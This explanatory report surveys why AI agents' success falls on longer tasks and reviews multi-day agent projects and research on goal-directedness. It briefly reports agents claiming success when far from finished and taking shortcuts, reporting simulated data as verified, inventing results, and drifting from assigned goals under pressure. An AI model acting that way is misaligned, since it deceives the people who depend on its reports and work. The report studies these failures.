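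Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to sort out. To calculate how much time an agent saves, METR would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the remaining work themselves.

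## Why success falls as tasks get longer

METR's curves show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. A longer task may give an agent more chances to make a mistake. It may also contain harder steps, or the agent's earlier work may make later steps more difficult.

### Compounding errors

The simplest account treats a task as a chain of n steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the steps before it, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then:

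P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln 0.5. The number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time is therefore:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the number of steps at 80% success.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

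When errors are rare, n₅₀ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time. Improving accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, but would hardly show on a test of single steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models complete keeps growing exponentially. However, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that under one standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation.

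### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue against the design of language models. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, as GPT-3 and its successors do.

LeCun pictured the correct answers as a tree of possible continuations. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the tree, and the argument depends on the model being unable to return once it has left. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but he thought only a model that doesn't generate text token by token could eliminate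 the problem.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, but that it is an open question whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Many are recoverable, as when the agent that repaired the leap-year function wrote a wrong rule, saw a test fail and corrected the rule. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then revise it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

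*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. It argues that most tokens become nearly certain once there is enough context, and that the number of risky ones grows more slowly than the text. If a 1,000-token answer depended on only 20 risky tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, it would be correct about 82% of the time.

Even when an agent repairs some of its mistakes, its success can still fall exponentially as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its rate of fatal mistakes is then 0.1%, so the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693, but the decline is still exponential. For success to fall more slowly than that, the rate of fatal mistakes has to drop as the task goes on, or the number of risky steps has to grow more slowly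 than the task.

LeCun's formula also sets no particular limit on task length unless someone can show that e will stop falling. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a run and succeeds half the time makes a fatal mistake on only about one token in 144,000. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the compounding-error argument describes only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not whether it has learned to make good plans.

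### Ord's half-life model

It is hard to count an agent's steps, since one command may change a single character or hundreds of files. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If t₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

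P(success) = 0.5^(t / t₅₀)

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

To get the 80% horizon, set the formula equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

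By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered their ratio, 0.25, close to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data. GPT-5 fits the prediction less well. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 137 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR's estimate for the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

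GPT-5's result alone doesn't refute the half-life model, because METR's range for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. METR also cautions that the 50% and 80% horizons aren't fully independent estimates, since both come from the same two-parameter curve. But that curve could have produced the predicted ratio if the data had fit it, and the half-life model predicts longer 80% horizons than METR estimates for other language models too. On METR's larger task suite from January 2026, it predicts 39 minutes for o3 (METR estimates 24), 69 for GPT-5 (32) and 103 for Claude Opus 4.5 (42).

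The misfit suggests that agents fail more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and less often on longer ones. Ord accepted this in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he discusses another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which used a Weibull curve:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / t₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the human testers had about 0.37. The table shows what different curves predict for the same 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

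| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model (k = 1) | 44 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, typical model (k = 0.6) | 21 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, human testers (k = 0.37) | 6 minutes | 33% |
| METR's logistic curve for GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 26% |

Ord notes that k changed little as models improved. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but the rate did not fall any faster as the task went on. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two differ greatly at high reliability. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

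A falling failure rate might mean that an agent that gets through the difficult opening of a task is fairly unlikely to fail afterwards. METR's success rates can't confirm this because they measure whether runs succeeded, not when they went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If an agent has a half-life of 40 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest, its overall 50% horizon is about 110 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, a ratio of 0.24, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

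GPT-5's results look partly like such a mixture, since METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. The human curve also combines people of different ability, as Ord pointed out in 2025. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but the curves alone are weak evidence of this.

### When the model already has the plan

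To isolate the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each round the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "chair" stands for 14 and "plant" for −30, the totals after those two words are 14 and −16. The task mainly tests what Sinha and colleagues call execution, which means carrying out steps that are already decided.

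Researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect in the first round. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, got through 15 rounds without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per round would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 rounds without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, although most of the small ones could do a single step almost perfectly.

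Accuracy in individual rounds also fell as the runs went on, so the failures did not come only from a constant error rate compounding. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. In round 100, they checked whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

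Length alone reduced accuracy somewhat, since even with an error-free history, models were less accurate in round 100 than in round 1. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and making the models larger didn't solve that problem. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that when the history is full of mistakes, a model trained to produce likely text continues the pattern, as AutoGPT may have done in its loops.

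Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them favor a correct result over a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the text no longer included their earlier reasoning, so they worked through each round afresh.

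Telling models to check their previous totals helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks. These results limit the reply to LeCun, because finding and fixing an error takes more steps, which can also go wrong.

In another experiment, the models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single response. The table shows the longest lists they could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

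| Model | Words in the list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Large models answering without visible reasoning | 6 or fewer |

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A person who needed five seconds per word would take about three hours to work through the same list, far longer than GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks. GPT-5 could therefore do simple steps reliably for much longer than that horizon suggests, so slips in routine work probably don't explain most of its failures on those tasks.

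The comparison is loose because several workers could split up a long addition, and METR wouldn't count it as one long task. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar advantage for reasoning when they replaced addition with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel.

The researchers consider success on their artificial task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also reviewed annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which steps in these runs are correct.

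### Comparing a long task with its parts

Software projects are much harder to control than lists of words. In July 2026 Peng and colleagues proposed a way to test whether an agent does worse on a long project than its performance on the separate parts would predict. Testers first divide the project into stages that software can check. They start the agent at each stage with all the earlier work correctly done, and measure its success rate q. If errors only compound, its expected success on the whole project is:

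P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The testers then let the same agent do the whole project on its own and calculate the "horizon residual":

residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Suppose an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. Multiplying those rates gives an expected success rate of about 41% for all four. If the agent manages only 10%, the residual, which is the natural log of the expected rate divided by the actual rate, is about 1.41. Compounding can't explain this fourfold shortfall. Harder late stages can't explain it either, because the separate success rates already reflect how hard each stage is for the agent. A negative residual means the agent did better than expected, perhaps because it repaired mistakes or learned something useful along the way.

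Peng and colleagues discuss several related experiments, though they ran none of their own. One of these, ChainSWE, has agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. It contains 304 bugs in 100 series. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems fixed when given the correct code. This is good evidence that agents' earlier changes made later work harder, because the bugs were the same in both cases.

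SWE-Milestone found a larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of software development, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. The cause is less clear here, because nobody multiplied the separate success rates to find out how much of the gap came from ordinary compounding.

The residual also depends on how testers divide the project into stages. For example, a clean starting point may reveal which files matter, making a stage easier than in a continuous run. Two reasonable divisions could even give residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues would draw no firm conclusion.

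### Where errors enter

In November 2026 Wang and colleagues published a study of 95 failed runs, mostly on questions that require research, from six systems in which several agents work together. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, that fault came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were bad decisions by agents that had enough information to make good ones. Another 26% were invented facts or results, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or ignored.

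Early errors are consistent with a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. If the rate were constant and half of all runs failed, the median first fatal error in the failed runs would come about 42% of the way through. But errors also make runs longer, which places them earlier as a fraction of the run. For example, the error made by the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex Turner falls near the beginning of its run partly because the wait was so long. The early median is therefore only weak evidence about how the failure rate changes.

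In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For instance, one agent noted that the distances for some gyms were simulated but still reported those gyms as verified.

Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. The study covered only failed runs, and runs in which an agent repaired its mistake may well have succeeded, so this result doesn't show that agents seldom repair mistakes.

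The annotations are also uncertain because Wang and colleagues had no measure of how well Claude agreed with human annotators using the same instructions. In 59% of the 88 runs, Claude's choice was within one step of the mistake that people had earlier labelled decisive, though the two labels are defined slightly differently.

Some failures had little to do with the agents' decisions. A text search of all 184 runs in the larger collection found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. All 26 were among the 58 runs of a single system. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

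Wang and colleagues also judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

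## Runs that last hours, days and weeks, 2025 to 2026

A week of work produces far more text than a context window can hold. When a team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler over two weeks in early 2026, the model took in about two billion tokens, counting repeats. Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse: how many decisions a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system still has information from earlier steps or sessions. An agent can do a very long task with a fairly small window if its scaffold keeps the right information and retrieves it when needed.

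### Carrying on after the window fills

Many scaffolds, including the Codex agent's, replace a long history with a summary of the goal, the work done so far and the work that remains. The agent then continues from the original instructions and this summary.

A summary can omit exact error messages, as well as the failed attempts and reasons for decisions that agents in 2023 lost when their context windows filled. For example, an agent working on the billing program might find that rounding every line of an invoice makes the yearly totals wrong, and so round only the final sum. If the summary records only "rounding fixed", the agent may later mistake the unrounded lines for a bug and start rounding them again. Each summary also draws on the previous one, so a guess recorded as fact in one summary can persist for the rest of the run.

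Files outside the context window preserve exact wording. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes agents that began every session with no memory of the last one. He told them to keep progress files up to date, and when stuck on a bug they often kept a list of failed approaches. Whatever an agent doesn't write down is lost, and an old note can mislead the agent in the next session about what still needs doing. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin had agents rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to the end. This keeps the notes short and current but deletes their history.

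Text files also can't preserve a program that was running when the session ended. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* describes saving the machine's memory, files and running programs together, so an agent can wait hours or days for a reviewer's comment and resume where it stopped. Cognition sells this system, so the description is also advertising.

A plan with a progress list shows an agent what work remains. It usually omits the reasons for the order of the steps, and it can't include problems that nobody has found yet. An agent may tick off every item and stop even though the parts don't work together. Lin first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for a web browser and then repeatedly told it to keep going. The model lost track of the work and often reported success when it was far from finished. Lin also found that agents given a list of specific tasks tended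 to neglect whatever wasn't on it.

Tests record requirements outside an agent's memory, so an agent with no history can run them and see what is broken. If the tests omit a requirement, the agent may build the wrong thing and still pass. Running tests can also use up the context window and the available time. Carlini made his tests print only a few lines and save the details to a file. He also added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running them.

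An agent can also hand part of the job to another agent, which has its own context window and sends back a short report. The first agent doesn't receive most of what the second one found, and the second has little information about the wider project. As a result, they can duplicate work or produce parts that don't fit together. Carlini's agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Lin's agents reported concerns and departures from the plan along with the finished work.

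### A C compiler for $20,000

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They wrote it in Rust, without internet access. A script started a new session whenever one ended. No agent was in charge, and each claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

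The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. The two-week run was therefore a series of much shorter ones, linked by the code, notes and tests.

The finished compiler had 100,000 lines. It could build Linux for three families of processors and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, and his help was decisive when the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. While there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could pick a different one, but the kernel was a single large task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

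To solve this, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled a randomly chosen remainder. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled. Agents could work in parallel again by looking for bugs in different files, but the method depended on having a working compiler to compare against, and few new products have a reference like that.

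The compiler had serious defects. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It used GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that part exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was still generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

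Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, which makes it a rough measure of progress. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. About three months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

### A browser written by thousands of agents

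The software company Cursor used many more agents. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted to learn how large numbers of them could work together and chose a web browser as the test project because it is complex and has detailed public specifications.

Lin's first team of agents had no hierarchy. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents failed to release the locks, which slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin later put one agent in charge of planning, assigning, reviewing and merging all the work. It stopped at random, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early.

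In the final design, a planning agent divided the project among other planners, which could divide their parts again. The planning agent wrote no code. Worker agents carried out single tasks, each on its own copy of the code. Lin found that GPT-5.2 kept to long assignments better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines. Lin said in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak. Nobody could steer a run once it had started, though Lin revised the instructions and the scaffold between runs. The agents had copies of the official web standards and reference images to compare their pages with. Cursor reported using trillions of tokens but gave no price.

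Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) went back through the last 100 saved versions, found none that compiled cleanly, and suggested that the browser had never worked.

The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that Cursor had published code outsiders couldn't build. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, said that he had since fixed the build errors. The last 100 saved versions were a tiny sample, since the project had nearly 30,000 a week later, and Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly.

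The errors came partly from a deliberate choice. When Lin required every change to be error-free, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. He therefore let agents submit work with small errors, which others usually soon fixed. New errors kept appearing at about the same rate, so the shared code usually contained some. Lin concluded that such a system needs a separate clean version, which an agent repairs before release.

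The "from scratch" claim also needs qualification. The agents used an existing library for part of the page layout, and their JavaScript engine started from a copy of Lin's earlier project. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents had to write themselves. The agents had also turned JavaScript off because the engine was unfinished.

### Two factoring records

RSA encryption relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. In September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, a challenge number of about 862 bits. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents helped. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (2026). He had found them with Claude.

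Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the calculation that factored RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude also managed the calculation, running it as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs that would otherwise have been idle. The method was no faster than before, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit numbers in common use.

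Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors, so it can't contain hidden defects like those found in the browser. But most of the ten days went into arithmetic that many machines could do separately, rather than into decisions, and Weis didn't record in his short announcement how often he had to step in. The record is good evidence that an agent can adapt difficult software and help run a large computation, but weaker evidence that an agent can keep a complicated project coherent for ten days.

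### Shops, games and a village

These projects all had an end point. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that finishes on delivery from responsibilities that continue as new events occur. Running a shop is one such responsibility. In February 2025 the company Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day to operate the machine.

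Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 in cash and unsold goods on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the test. Its worst run ended below $500. In one failed run, the agent acted as though a delivery had already arrived, couldn't stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI. Andon Labs found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled, so a larger window alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

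A harder version, from November 2025, simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with just under $5,000 on average, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Stronger models have appeared since.

Pokémon games also take thousands of steps, but they have an ending. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days stuck in a single cave. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May after roughly 800 hours, using a scaffold that supplied information about the map. A second run took about half as long. A person typically takes a few dozen hours. Google reported that once the history passed about 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans, even though the model could accept a million tokens.

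In April 2025 the nonprofit Sage opened the AI Village, which gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a common goal. The first group raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. A later group organised a story reading for about 20 people in a San Francisco park. People could send the agents suggestions during these early projects, so the results don't show what the agents would have achieved alone.

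### One long run or many short ones

Several short attempts can be better than one long one if each has a chance of finishing the task and a reliable check can pick out the best. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on the machine learning problems of RE-Bench, giving both the same total working time. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, even though the agents could divide that time into many short attempts and keep the best result. The models are now old, and the experiment matched the two sides on time rather than on money spent.

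Separate short attempts don't help when none of them can finish the job. Carlini's sessions were short too, but each one built on the code left by earlier sessions. Lin found that agents needed periodic fresh starts to stop them drifting from the task. A project can continue through a series of short sessions, each with a clean context, provided the files and tests preserve what later sessions need.

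There is less evidence about whether a large team is worth its cost. Lin reports that his system's token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but the browser's quality may have grown much more slowly. His critic then built a simpler browser with one Codex agent in three days, using 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026) tried it and reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed a real web page almost correctly.

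In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, the programmer, who writes as embedding-shape, let Codex manage its context window and gave it one file of requirements and another of general instructions. A skilled person guided the agent throughout and the two browsers had different features, so this wasn't an equal-cost test. But it shows that a basic browser doesn't require a million lines of code or thousands of agents, and that some human direction can replace a great deal of computation.

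## Whether these systems pursue goals

The agents that wrote the C compiler worked on it for two weeks, partly because Carlini's script kept restarting them, so their persistence doesn't by itself show that they were trying to finish it. Researchers disagree about whether a model in such a system pursues a goal or only continues text that describes one. The answer affects what to expect from long runs. An agent that pursues a result should look for another way when its first attempt fails, and may find one its developers didn't want, whereas an agent that only continues a pattern should drift when the pattern is misleading.

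### A definition that can be tested

A system pursues a goal to the extent that it chooses actions for their result, tries another way when something blocks the first, and keeps the same aim over a long run. Testers can check the first behavior by rearranging the situation so that a different action produces the result, the second by putting an obstacle in the way, and the third by lengthening the run and adding distractions.

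A thermostat meets the definition only slightly. It turns on the heating when the room is cold, but it can't try anything else if the heater breaks. The agent that repaired the leap-year function meets the definition better, because it wrote a different rule when its first one failed a test. The text-game agent handled an obstacle badly when it kept trying to clean a knife without being at the sink. The Vending-Bench agent, which closed its business over a misread delivery, did badly at keeping to its aim.

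A system can meet this definition without being conscious or wanting anything as a person does. To apply the definition, testers have to separate effort from ability, because an agent can do everything it is capable of and still fail at a task.

### Where a goal can come from

The programmer's request to find and fix a fault is a goal given in the prompt. If she changes the request, the agent should do something else.

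Training can also produce a tendency that shows up across many prompts, such as making tests pass even when the user cares more about clear code. Researchers can detect such a tendency by giving the same prompt to versions of a model from different stages of training.

An aim that a system sets for itself is harder to identify. Agents constantly choose intermediate steps, such as reading a failing test before editing a file, but these serve the assigned task. A self-set aim in a stronger sense would continue even when it no longer served that task. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents drift from their goals, discusses one way this could happen, called intrinsification. For example, an agent told to make money to fund a project might keep making money after the project had all it needed. Researchers would still have to rule out a trained tendency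 or a misleading pattern in the text as the cause.

### The view that the model only predicts

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model like GPT is a simulator, which continues whatever situation its text describes. As Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI had imagined agents with built-in goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that people were wrong to put models like GPT in any of these categories.

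The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person carrying out a plan and a rock rolling downhill but have no plan of their own. Likewise, one model can continue a story about a ruthless banker, a story about a saint, or a weather report. On this view, the characters may have goals, but the model doesn't.

The way developers build agents gives this view some support. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents whose beliefs, desires and plans are recorded in text files outside the model. In one set of experiments, each agent began with a written backstory that gave its occupation, relationships and goals. Editing such a file can give the agent a new goal without changing the model.

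But Janus was writing about models trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards a model for the result of what it writes, whether or not a person would have written anything similar. The trained model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but those probabilities are no longer just estimates of how existing text would continue. A defender of the view can reply that the model now simulates a more determined and capable character. That may be right, but the character's determination would then come partly from training, not just the prompt.

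### The view that reliable results are enough

The opposing view is that a system pursues a goal if it reliably reaches a result even when conditions change, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. This view draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as a rational agent when that helps predict its behaviour. A player can predict many of a chess program's moves by asking what would help it win, without knowing anything about its code. Arike and colleagues study agents this way and make no claims about the agents' inner states.

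Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a formal account that counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. They give the example of a mouse in a maze. If the mouse heads for the cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or simply something to eat, and all three goals predict the same path. A lack of ability can also hide a goal, since a mouse that can't smell may wander at random however much it wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

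Experimenters can reduce the first problem by creating situations where the candidate goals call for different actions, such as a maze with bread at one end and cheese at the other. This will never single out one exact description of the goal, but it can answer narrower questions, such as whether a model does what its user wants or what it expects to be rewarded for.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

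A good simulation of someone pursuing a goal will also reach results, so success on a task can't decide between these views. They differ on what controls the behaviour. If the text supplies the goal, misleading text should easily pull a model off course. If the model contributes something of its own, its behaviour should hold up when the text changes, and different models should behave differently given the same text. Evidence that the network internally tracks a goal and plans towards it would also count against the simplest version of the prediction view.

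Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both kinds of evidence. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes one step at a time towards a marked square, with the whole map in its prompt. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. In another set of mazes, the model needed a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded in all 100 runs.

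When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Some mazes had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs, although an agent with no preference would take that route about half the time. This is possibly because keys usually matter in the stories and games a model learns from. The agent pursued the assigned goal, but such associations may have affected how it did so.

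Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read information from the network's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions broadly agreed with the recovered maps. This suggests that the model represents the goal and works towards it, although a classifier can sometimes recover information that a network doesn't use. The result comes from one fairly small model in a simple setting.

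### How fully models use their abilities

To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model's result on a task with the result it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

Here R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of choosing at random, and R_full is the result expected from full use of the model's abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm. The model's towers average 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

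In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error, typically about 10% of its height, and the models were told they could measure again. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate how tall a tower each model should be able to build.

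Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed, particularly on tasks that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its abilities.

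The models ranked in much the same order on all the main tasks. In another test, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through, and the models could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more. Since all the models received the same instructions, the prompt alone can't explain these differences.

Everitt and colleagues' score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still be directed towards something else. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring.

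### Drift from an assigned goal

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep a goal over a long run. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different shares. Over 30 rounds of trading, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

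The drift score compares the share of the available money that the agent invested according to its goal, with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. The researchers counted negative results as zero and averaged over 20 runs. When the goal was stated plainly, four models from 2024 had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. Telling the models that this was their only goal reduced the drift in every case.

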